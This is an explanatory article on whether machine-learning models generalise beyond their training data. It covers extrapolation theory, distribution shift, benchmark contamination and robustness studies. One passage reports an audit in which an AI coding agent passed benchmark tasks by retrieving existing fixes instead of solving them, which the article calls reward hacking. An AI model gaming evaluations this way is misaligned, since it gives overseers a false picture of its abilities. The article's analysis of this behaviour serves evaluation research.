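# Can machine learning systems generalise to situations they have never experienced?

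## What makes a situation new to a learned model?

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To build a program that tells harmless moles from melanomas, a programmer collects labelled photographs and runs an algorithm that adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match the labels. The adjusted function is the model, and generalisation is its success on cases outside the collection. A model that could not generalise would be useless, because the photographs in the collection are already labelled. But cases can differ from the collection in many ways. A new case might be the next patient at the same clinic, a photograph from an unfamiliar camera, or a disease that no doctor had described when the programmer gathered the data. Models work on some of these cases and fail on others, so whether a model generalises depends on what is new about the case.

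### Fitting a function to examples

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, starts the theory of supervised learning from a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), a loss function and a class of candidate functions. Here x is an input such as a photograph, y is the right answer, and the loss ℓ(f(x), y) is a number that grows as the answer of the model f gets worse. Training searches the candidates for one with a low average loss over the n examples:

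(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The search adjusts numbers called weights, but users care about the model's expected loss on future cases. That expectation is undefined until someone specifies the distribution those cases come from.

The training distribution is the probability distribution that produces the training examples. Its support is the set of inputs it can produce, however rarely. Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and data from any other distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD). A distribution shift is a difference between the data in training and the data in use. Extrapolation is prediction at inputs outside the support.

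Practitioners usually hold out some examples before training and score the model on them afterwards. These examples come from the training distribution, so the score is a fair estimate of the expected loss under that distribution, but not under any other. Two functions can agree on every input the training distribution produces and disagree on all others, yet they would get the same held-out score. Which one training produces depends on the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to one function over others that fit the data equally well.

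*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares a recursive learner with one that writes out its reasoning in a single sequence, both trained on the same sets of expressions. On held-out expressions from the same generator, both reached near-perfect accuracy on final answers once the training set was large enough. Large gaps between them appeared only when the test distribution changed, so the held-out scores alone would not have revealed the difference.

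Many of the models in this debate are language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word or word fragment of a text. They can therefore continue any text a user gives them, called the prompt. Developers first train them on a very large body of writing, then on examples of instructions with good responses, and often on human judgements of their answers. Many also write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and each step becomes input for the next.

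Other models act by following a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. A thermostat follows a very simple policy. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding the outcomes of its actions instead of giving it correct actions to copy. The policy's behaviour therefore partly determines which situations it learns from.

### Kinds of novelty

Take a driver who learned in one mostly dry town. Seven kinds of novelty may lie ahead:

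- A new example of a familiar kind: the usual commute, with different cars on the road.
- A changed mix of familiar inputs: a move to a town where it rains every day, after a few wet days at home.
- A new combination of familiar parts: a van in the rain, after vans in the dry and small cars in the rain.
- A longer or deeper problem: directions with thirty turns, after directions with at most five.
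- An input outside the support: black ice, for the first time.
- A new task: reversing with a trailer.
- A new environment with unknown rules: a machine with unlabelled levers, whose effects the driver can discover only by pulling them.

Of the items in the list, held-out scores measure only success on new examples of a familiar kind. Much out-of-distribution (OOD) research goes one step further and assumes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer to any given input does not. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) applies the same idea to tasks instead of inputs. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. The paper tests whether this still works for tasks from outside the region of "task space" that supplied the training tasks.

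These kinds of novelty overlap. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) studies how to predict the effects of drug combinations from trials in which each patient sample received one drug at a time. The data include the doses of each drug alone, but every combined dose lies outside the training support, so predicting its effect is formally extrapolation. New combinations are still worth distinguishing from unfamiliar conditions such as black ice, because the learner can use the effect of each part, which can be enough under strong assumptions about how the parts interact.

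The label "out of distribution" (OOD) is even vaguer for policies. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists what may have changed: the starting situation, what the agent can observe, how the environment responds to actions, what earns reward, or several of these. A robot with a dirty camera and a robot on a slippery floor are both OOD, but they need different remedies.

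### Why geometry does not settle it

A measurement might replace the list. Each input can be treated as a point, so a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point with 784 coordinates. The convex hull of a data set is the smallest convex shape that contains all its points, like a rubber band around pins in a board. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation as prediction inside the hull and extrapolation as prediction outside it, and show that almost everything is extrapolation under this definition.

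They start from a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands in the hull of the earlier ones goes to zero if there are fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d of them, and to one if there are more. As a rough guide, the threshold is eleven trillion examples for 100 dimensions and a 116-digit number for 784. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that this happens because volume in high dimensions concentrates near the surface of a shape. Shrinking the radius of a 100-dimensional ball by 5% leaves 0.95^100 of its volume, or about 0.6%. So a new point almost always lies near the edge, outside the hull of the earlier points, even without distribution shift.

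The same is true of real images. Balestriero and colleagues took the features that a trained network computes for the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and kept a few of the 512 feature dimensions at random. With 10 dimensions, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did. Networks still classify test images outside the hull well.

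In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that these are the wrong coordinates. Data spread across many dimensions may need only a few numbers to describe, just as one number can locate a point on a wire coiled through three dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the features of small image classifiers with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes data through a narrow layer and then rebuilds them. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and in that smaller space most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training data. But the share inside the hull had no obvious relation to accuracy, which was better predicted by closeness to individual training examples.

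The two papers disagree about whether networks interpolate, but agree that the hull is a poor guide to which inputs networks handle badly. The hull also differs from the support of the training distribution. A fresh draw from that distribution belongs to the support even when it falls outside the hull. The pixel-by-pixel average of a cat photograph and a car photograph from the training set lies inside the hull, but it looks like a double exposure that hardly any camera would produce. Closeness to the training data is a more promising idea, but it needs a measure of distance, and the useful measure depends on what the network has learned.

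### When nobody knows what the model has seen

With large language models, it is hard even to establish what the training distribution is. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that each stage of training has its own distribution, and that outsiders often cannot inspect the largest of them. An input may also resemble the data from one stage but not another. For example, a programming request in an odd format may resemble plenty of the raw text but none of the instruction examples, and the model then fails to follow the instruction even though it has the knowledge.

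A model may have seen its test questions during training. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, and most benchmarks are on the web. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, with tests that a correct repair must pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original human repair, or verbatim details of the problem, for at least some tasks. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned both the parameter and roughly which release had introduced it.

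*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a more direct check. Its experiments gave models a few solved questions and one unsolved question, and let them keep writing after the answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the reference answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval this way, including a typing error in one of the originals. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. Counting every leaked item as wrong lowered the Baidu model's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. That correction is harsh, since a model might have solved some leaked items without having seen them, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on recall.

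Exact copies of test questions are easier to find in training data than reworded versions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found such duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of problems from the contest site CodeForces. Olmo 3's developers had filtered the data, but standard filters look for shared strings of text, and none that the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

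They then gave Olmo 3 extra training on reworded versions of half the puzzles in a reasoning test called MuSR. Its score rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on that half, and by the same amount on the other half. They estimate that real training data contains duplicates at a rate of about 4 in 10,000 examples for each duplicated item. At that rate, three different models still scored 10 to 11 points higher on the puzzles without duplicates than after clean training. Olmo 3's score on a related detective-story test stayed about the same, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to MuSR. The evidence for this is weak, because Olmo 3 was near chance on the detective stories to begin with, and in the programming experiment the gains did carry over to a second test. Still, when training on near-copies of some questions raises scores on other questions in the same benchmark, the model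 is succeeding on new examples of a familiar kind, even if the benchmark is meant to test something broader.

### Tests that the training data cannot contain

The surest way to know that a situation is new to a model is to control its training data completely. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations: moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and rotating the string by one position. The models got the whole chain of reasoning and the answer right 100% of the time on pairs of operations from training, but only 0.01% of the time when both operations were familiar and the pair was new. They improved quickly after further training in which just 0.015% of the examples were of the missing kind. Nobody would notice so small a share in a web-sized body of text.

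Such control makes the test less realistic. With two operations, there are only four ordered pairs to learn from, so the data do little to favour a general rule over a few memorised ones. A failure in this setting does not directly imply that models trained on text about millions of different procedures would also fail.

Hidden test sets keep realistic questions and withhold them from the public, but the questions still leak, though more slowly. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) lists several routes, including services that aggregate data from many places and distillation, which is training one model on another's output. An easier method is to alter known tasks. Lo and Lo (2026) built a test called MaxxBench by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun in which the success rate of Kimi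 K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Both models kept most of their original success rate, and some of the loss may mean only that the altered tasks are harder.

Another option is to write new questions. In *First Proof*, Srivastava, Ward and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own mathematical research. They had never made the answers public, and they kept them encrypted until AI systems had tried the questions. The organisers tested the second batch more strictly, running four systems themselves with a 24-hour limit and having 30 mathematicians referee the proofs without knowing which system had written which (Moskowitz, *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*). Seven of the ten problems received at least one proof that was flawless or needed only minor revision,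 according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). In the third batch, in October 2026, the best system solved nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The problems and scoring changed between batches, so the results cannot be read as a trend.

Scores like these cannot come from memorised answers, but it is still unclear how new the problems were in any deeper sense, because a published method can answer an unpublished question. Referees of the second batch found that some correct proofs followed published work so closely, without citing it, that a journal would have rejected them as plagiarism, while others differed significantly from the human authors' proofs.

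### The weights and the system around them

Three of the four entrants in the second batch were harnesses, which *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes as code that calls publicly available models. A harness may spend hours having one model draft an argument, sending the draft to a second model for criticism, and starting again. The most successful entrant was a harness, and its computing cost was $3,186, against $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Its result measures models, search and checking together, so it does not show what a model would have produced in a single attempt.

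Wang and colleagues argue that for some inputs, no practical adjustment of a model's weights will produce the right answer. The argument is convincing for facts, since tuning a model on old data cannot supply the result of yesterday's election, which a system with access to current information could look up. Their second example, exact arithmetic on long numbers, is less secure because it rests on how past networks have performed. A correct prediction in a new situation can come from a function learned in training that extends to that situation, or from reasoning, search or experiment during use.

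The second route has its own form of leakage. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain audited an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 for the software company Cursor. The agent was tested on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended after abandoning SWE-bench Verified. (OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.) In 63% of its successes, the agent had retrieved the existing fix from the project's history or the web instead of working one out. Its scores dropped sharply when the auditors blocked both sources. The material a system with tools has "seen" therefore includes whatever it can look up while it works.

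## What can be known about a function outside the data it was learned from?

Suppose a learner sees the values of sin(x) for inputs between −π and π. The sine fits these data, and so, very nearly, does its degree-9 Taylor polynomial:

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

Inside the window, the two curves differ by at most about 0.007. They differ by 12 at 2π and by 796 at 3π, because the sine is zero at both points while the polynomial keeps climbing.

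Precise measurements would rule out this polynomial, but not every alternative to the sine. The functions sin(x) + c·max(0, x − π)², one for each number c, all match the sine exactly throughout the window, because the second term is zero up to x = π. At 3π they differ from the sine by about 39c, and c can be any number. Even perfect measurements at every point of the window therefore leave the value at 3π open. Making that value identifiable, meaning that only one possibility remains, requires an added assumption.

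Noise makes it harder to tell which function is the true one. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, consider someone who knows that the truth is one of two functions and has n noisy measurements from the window. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the functions there, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Whatever method they use to choose, its chance of being right is at most Φ(√n·ε/2σ) for at least one of the two functions, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and its polynomial, ε is about 0.0015. With σ = 0.1, a thousand measurements give a limit of 59%, compared with 50% for guessing, and reaching 95% takes more than 50,000. The limit also applies to cross-validation, the standard practice of holding out parts of the training data in turn and keeping the model that predicts them best.

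### Hume and the no-free-lunch theorems

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that experience cannot justify the belief that the future will resemble the past, since any such justification would already rely on that belief. The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s make a similar point by counting possible outcomes. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the example of someone who predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories. Any prediction rule makes no errors in one of them, one error in three of them, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. Averaged over all eight, every rule is wrong half the time, including one that always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far.

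That average gives all eight histories equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because past mornings then carry no information about the next one. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) adds that real problems share a great deal of structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit it well. The theorems still support a more modest conclusion, that any fixed rule for getting from data to predictions has a bias, and its success depends on how well that bias matches the problems it is used on. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses the match as an inner product, a sum over all possible target functions. The sine example is harder to dismiss than the theorems because it doesn't rely on an average over implausible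 worlds. Both candidates are smooth and simple, so a general preference for smooth, simple functions does not decide between them.

### What a network assumes by default

A trained network still gives an answer at 3π. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Their output consists of straight pieces joined at a finite number of kinks, so it must eventually become straight. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that this happens quickly for two-layer networks in an idealised limit (infinitely wide, with infinitesimal training steps). The slope along any direction from the origin comes within ε of a constant at a distance proportional to 1/ε. In experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines fitted the outputs beyond the training range almost perfectly, with R² always above 0.99.

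If a ReLU network has learned x² on the interval from −1 to 1 and continues past x = 1 in a straight line with the slope at that edge, which is 2, it predicts 1 + 2·2 = 5 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. At x = 10, it predicts 19 instead of 100.

If the true function is linear, the network's straight continuation can be correct, but only with suitable training data. Xu and colleagues proved that the network converges to the true function when the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some input features were always negative or one never varied. They suggest this is one reason accidental correlations harm generalisation. For example, if camels appear only in deserts, the data leave some directions uncovered.

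Networks built from other units extrapolate differently. Networks of tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, extrapolated the tanh function well and other functions badly. Networks of squaring units extrapolated quadratics, but only when they had two layers, because additional layers produce polynomials of higher degree.

Aguilar and colleagues trained a tanh network on the sine function. Its error was 0.3% inside the training window and 156% between π and 3π, relative to the average size of the sine there. An identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs, instead of x, had an error of 0.3% in both regions. Sine and cosine repeat, so its inputs outside the window matched inputs from inside it. The second network's task was easy because one of its inputs was the answer, but its error inside the window was no lower than the first network's.

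When the first network was trained on values from the Taylor polynomial instead, its continuation hardly changed, and its error was again about 100%. TimesFM, a forecasting model that Google had already trained on other time series, continued the sine with an error of only 9%, but it also continued the polynomial's values as a sine. Its earlier training had apparently biased it towards repeating patterns, which was right for the sine but wrong for the polynomial.

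The same researchers then fitted models to 1,881 real planets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance of their stars, and used them to predict the orbital periods of 481 planets farther out. A network given the orbital distance and the star's mass was 7% off for the inner planets and 79% off for the outer ones. Under Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is a linear function of the logarithms of distance and mass, and a linear fit to these logarithms was only 3.8% off for the outer planets. A network given the same logarithms was still 61% off, so accurate prediction also required a model that extrapolates linearly.

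### A bound on error in a new domain

Learning theory has a more general way to relate old errors to new ones. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues consider a spam filter that a company trains on its current users' mail (the source, S) and then gives to a new user (the target, T). The filter h comes from some class H of possible filters, and the error is the share of messages it gets wrong. They prove that

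target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½·d(S, T) + λ

with a further term, which shrinks as the samples grow, when d has to be estimated.

- The source error is what held-out messages from current users measure.
- The divergence d(S, T) concerns pairs of filters in H. For each pair, take how often the two disagree on source mail and how often they disagree on target mail. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these rates. If two filters agree on almost all the old mail and disagree on much of the new, the old mail cannot show which is better. Estimating d takes no labels, only a sample of messages from each side.
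- The joint error λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single filter in H achieves. If the new user regards newsletters as spam and everyone else wants them, no filter suits both, and λ is large.

If the supports do not overlap, no message the new user receives could have come from the old distribution. A flexible class then contains two filters that agree on all the old mail and disagree on all the new. The gap is 1 and d is 2, so the bound on the target error is at least 1, and even a filter that is always wrong satisfies it. A less flexible class can have a smaller divergence, but λ is then small only if one of its few filters happens to work on both the old and the new mail, which nobody can check without labels from the target.

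Under covariate shift, only the inputs change between the training data and the target data. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that even then, no algorithm without target labels can guarantee success unless the two sets of inputs are similar and a single classifier performs well on both. They also examined a popular remedy, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the target data. This reweighting can greatly improve the result on one task and ruin it on another, even when the two tasks look identical in all the data available for training.

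### Smooth functions

Stronger guarantees are possible for holomorphic functions, which have a derivative even when their inputs are complex numbers. Such a function equals its own Taylor series near every point, and its values on any interval, however short, determine it everywhere it extends. Assuming that the true function is holomorphic therefore rules out all the rivals built from max(0, x − π)². It does not rule out the degree-9 polynomial, which is also holomorphic and differs from the sine by less than the error in many measurements. A usable guarantee also needs a limit on how large the function can get.

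Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, give such a guarantee for functions of many inputs, even infinitely many. In training, each input lies between −1 and 1. The function must be holomorphic and bounded on a region of complex numbers around this box. An overall allowance ε and a number bᵢ for each input fix the size of the region, with a smaller bᵢ meaning a smoother dependence on that input. Test inputs may lie anywhere between −ω and ω, with any distribution, as long as the bᵢ fall off fast enough and

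(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1)·Σbᵢ < ε, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1)

Without noise, the error then shrinks roughly like m^(1 − 1/p), where m is the number of training examples and p is between 0 and 1. For p = ½, the error falls roughly as 1/m. A test box 25% wider than the training box then requires Σbᵢ to be below ε/7, and one twice as wide requires it to be below ε/51, because extrapolating further takes a smoother function.

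General bounds such as Ben-David's add a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions, and more training data cannot reduce that penalty. In Adcock and colleagues' result, the error goes to zero as training data is added, even if every test input is outside the training box. They prove a similar result for operators, which turn one function into another, such as the initial state of a fluid into a later one. In their experiments, one network learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, and another learned the flow of a fluid. Errors far from the training distribution kept falling as examples were added, though more slowly than errors within it.

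The theorems concern the best fit within specially constructed families of polynomials and networks. They do not guarantee that ordinary training of an ordinary network will find that fit. The model can be fitted without knowing the bᵢ in advance, but the guarantee holds only if the function is smooth enough. Mathematicians have proved for many differential equations that the solution depends holomorphically on the equation's parameters, so the smoothness assumption is most secure when the equation is already known.

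### Across a phase transition

A magnet loses its magnetism when heated past a critical temperature. Measurements above that temperature can be used to predict what happens below it, even though the behaviour there is qualitatively different. This is possible because the free energy, which determines the magnetisation, can change smoothly through the transition. In a standard model, the free energy of a hot magnet has one minimum, at zero magnetisation. As the magnet cools, this minimum flattens and splits into two, and the magnet settles in one of them. A curve fitted to the measurements above the critical temperature can therefore predict the split if it captures the flattening.

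In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) tested this idea on five systems by fitting models on one side of a transition and predicting the other. They compared polynomials and neural networks with kernel methods, which predict from a measure of similarity between inputs and include the Gaussian process. The table gives the average error in the unseen phase as a percentage of the true values' standard deviation.

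| System | Polynomial | Gaussian process | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet (formula) | 7.8 | 5.5 | 28.8 |
| Liquid mixture (formula) | 2.4 | 0.0 | 36.5 |
| Electron in a vibrating crystal (simulation) | 3.5 | 2.3 | 39.5 |
| Fluid heated from below (simulation) | 11.2 | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| Superconductor (laboratory data) | 11.9 | 5.4 | 23.1 |

The tanh network did best on the heated fluid because its output levels off outside its data, and so stops depending on how strongly the fluid is heated. This happened to be correct, because in the unseen phase the fluid is still and its temperature profile does not depend on the heating. Even so, the network misplaced the transition by 11%, compared with 5% or less for the other methods.

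Wei and colleagues also bound the error in the unseen phase before anyone has measured it. They assume that the mismatch between the truth and the fitted model belongs to a limited family, such as polynomials of a given degree. The mean squared error in the new region is then at most Γ times the mean squared error in the training region, where Γ is the largest ratio between the two errors that any member of the family can reach. Γ depends only on the family and on where the inputs lie. If the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the new ones between 2 and 4, Γ is about 29 when the mismatch is a straight line, about 1,075 when it can be a parabola, and infinite when it can be any function.

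The bound held in all five systems, and it grew steeply but predictably, as a power of the distance between the training data and the transition. But the polynomial family contains the true function exactly only for the magnet. For the other four systems, the bound assumes that a low-degree polynomial is close enough to the true function, and the evidence for this assumption is that the bound held.

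### Rare events

Flood engineers have to estimate the height of a flood worse than any on record. Strictly, this need not be extrapolation beyond the support, because the next record flood may come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. It is still a prediction where there are no data. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, review a theory that supplies the missing assumption. For most familiar distributions, the part above a high threshold u is close to a generalised Pareto distribution, which has just two parameters: a scale σ and a shape γ. If values exceed u with probability q₀, then the level they exceed with a smaller probability q is approximately

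u + (σ/γ)·((q₀/q)^γ − 1)

Suppose a river rises above 5 metres on one day in 100, and σ is 1 metre. The level it exceeds on one day in 10,000 is 8.0 metres for a γ of −0.2, 9.6 metres for a γ close to zero, and 12.6 metres for a γ of 0.2. The theory narrows an unlimited range of possible tails to a single family, but the answer still depends heavily on γ, which statisticians must estimate from the few observations above the threshold. A higher threshold improves the approximation but leaves fewer observations to estimate it from. No such short formula covers every way that extremes of several quantities, such as the levels of two rivers, can coincide.

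### Which assumptions can the data test?

Each of these guarantees depends on an assumption about the region without data. Zhao points out that no method can do well in every conceivable environment, because some have arbitrary labels, so someone has to specify which environments are plausible. One can instead assume that a new case is built from familiar parts by familiar rules, or that a causal mechanism stays the same when its surroundings change.

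Ordinary held-out scores are a poor test of such assumptions. In another experiment on repeating functions, Aguilar and colleagues gave a network sine and cosine inputs whose frequency was off by 10%. Its error inside the training window was 0.004, half that of a network with the correct frequency. Outside the window, its error was about 30 times higher.

One proposal is to hold out the edge of the data instead of random points. The modeller fits each candidate to the interior, scores it on a strip just beyond, and keeps the one that scores best. In 300 trials with a sine function and four candidate descriptions, this test picked the periodic one every time. Cross-validation picked it in 81% of trials and chose a polynomial of degree 7 or 9 in the rest. The strip has to be wide enough that the candidates' predictions differ more there than in the interior, so the test works best on assumptions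 that fail a short distance beyond the interior.

For the river, an engineer can fit γ above several thresholds and check whether the estimates stabilise. For the spam filter, unlabelled mail from the new user is enough to estimate the divergence but not λ. A poor fit inside the training region can show that a polynomial family is too small, but a family that fits well there may still be inadequate elsewhere. No finite set of measurements can establish that a function is holomorphic. If the rule changes exactly where the data stop, no test on those data can detect the change. For example, sin(x) + c·max(0, x − π)² has the same values on inputs up to π whatever the value of c.

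## How well do models hold up when real-world data change?

Researchers can use theory to state the assumptions under which a tumour detector would work in a second hospital, but they have to test it on that hospital's data to find out whether it does. They therefore train models on data from some places or years and test them on data from others. They call a change in the data a natural distribution shift if it occurs in the real world, and a synthetic shift if they create it, for example by blurring photographs.

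### New cameras and new hospitals

WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, is a collection of datasets for testing models on real-world data that differ from their training data. In iWildCam, a model identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras that supplied no training data. In FMoW, it classifies land use in satellite images taken in later years than the training images. In Camelyon17, it detects tumour tissue on slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. On every dataset, models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse on the shifted data.

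By 2020, researchers had proposed many training methods to help models cope with changes in data. One is invariant risk minimisation, which trains a model to rely on features that have the same relation to the answer in every training environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared these methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), using a testing program called DomainBed that tuned every method in the same way. Ordinary training did about as well as the best of them. Some of the gains in earlier papers had apparently come from uneven tuning.

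Miller, Taori and colleagues found in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also tended to have higher accuracy on shifted data. The correlation was strong across a wide range of models, both on variants of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on the satellite and wildlife images in WILDS. A model that follows this trend can still lose a lot of accuracy when the data change, but the model with the best held-out score on the original distribution is usually also the best choice for the new data. Theory does not guarantee this, since functions that agree on the training distribution can disagree anywhere else, but trained networks evidently differ from one another in more orderly ways than arbitrary functions do.

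The correlation was weaker for the hospital slides and for some synthetic shifts. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that it can even turn negative. They point to the combination of noisy training data and nuisance features, which are details with no bearing on the right answer. To fit a mislabelled photograph of an animal, a network has to use something other than the animal, perhaps a pattern in the grass. This may do little harm while the grass looks as it did in training, but a lot when the grass changes. They proved that a linear classifier's error after a shift must be large under certain conditions on the noise and the nuisance features. The correlation is common but can fail, so a developer with messy data should check it before relying on it.

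### Does success on one shift predict success on another?

Developers can rarely test a model on every change that its users will bring, so they often have to judge from one test on changed data how it will handle other changes. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether one such test can predict the results of others. They used natural language inference, a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They trained four sizes of Meta's OPT model and three sizes of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2, each on up to 128 examples from one of two datasets, and repeatedly tested them on seven other datasets during training.

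Scores on two shifted tests may rise together just because the model is getting better at the task in general. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts each shifted score from the in-distribution score. They then calculated how far the model was above or below the curve at each point in training, and correlated these residuals for each pair of tests. They found no consistent pattern. The same two tests could have a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones.

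A model that does better than another on one new dataset can do worse on the next. After training on a dataset called SNLI, the largest models of the two families, OPT with 30 billion weights and OLMo2 with 32 billion, scored 96% and 98% on that dataset. On SciTail, which uses sentences from science questions, OPT scored 77% and OLMo2 scored 61%. On PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words, OLMo2 scored 70% and OPT scored 50%, which is no better than guessing.

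The residuals probably make the results look more chaotic than they are. When a model stays at chance on a test throughout training, as OPT did on PAWS, its residuals there are mostly noise and cannot correlate with anything. General ability also still helped. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT was the best of the four sizes on five of the seven shifted tests. The study covers one task, and its newest model dates from March 2025.

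### The same puzzle with different numbers

Language models can also fail on changes much smaller than a move to a new hospital. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a puzzle about a girl named Alice. Given how many brothers and sisters Alice has, the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than Alice's number of sisters, because Alice is his sister too. The puzzle has four versions, which differ in the numbers, none above seven, and in whether the brothers or the sisters are mentioned first. Each model attempted each version at least 30 times with each of several prompts.

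GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Averaged over the versions of the problem, GPT-4 was right 48% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4o 59%. Most of the other language models, which dated from 2023 and 2024, scored well below 40%, and some never gave a correct answer.

Control questions ruled out the simplest explanations. The same models did well when asked how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. Counting the girls takes the same sum as the original puzzle, so the models could read the numbers and add them, but they did not reliably work out which sum the puzzle called for. A puzzle with different small numbers is just a new example of a familiar kind, which is supposed to be the easy kind of novelty.

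Training on the puzzle did not fix the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the puzzle became public, solved nearly all the original versions but did badly on a close variant that describes Alice's siblings and her brother Bob's siblings separately. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the original had leaked into its training data. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original puzzle, and it too scored near-perfectly on most of the original versions but poorly on the variant.

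Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, did better on average. Their scores still varied widely across six versions of a puzzle in which friends replace the siblings, and their scores on a harder test did not predict how well they would do on these versions. MATH-500, in the table below, is a set of competition-style mathematics problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends puzzle |
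|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the friends puzzle and two harder ones, and their scores varied much less. Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that these models had trained on similar puzzles.

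Scores on multiple-choice tests can be just as sensitive to details that should not matter. In *Large Language Models Badly Generalize*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed the length of the answer options in MMLU, a large set of exam questions, but not the questions. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a very small model, scored 60 on the original test, 89 with one set of changes and 36 with another. Guessing among the four options would give 25. One cause was the model's tendency to choose long wrong answers. GPT-4o, a much larger model, lost 25 points when the type of problem changed, although some of that loss may be because the new format was harder.

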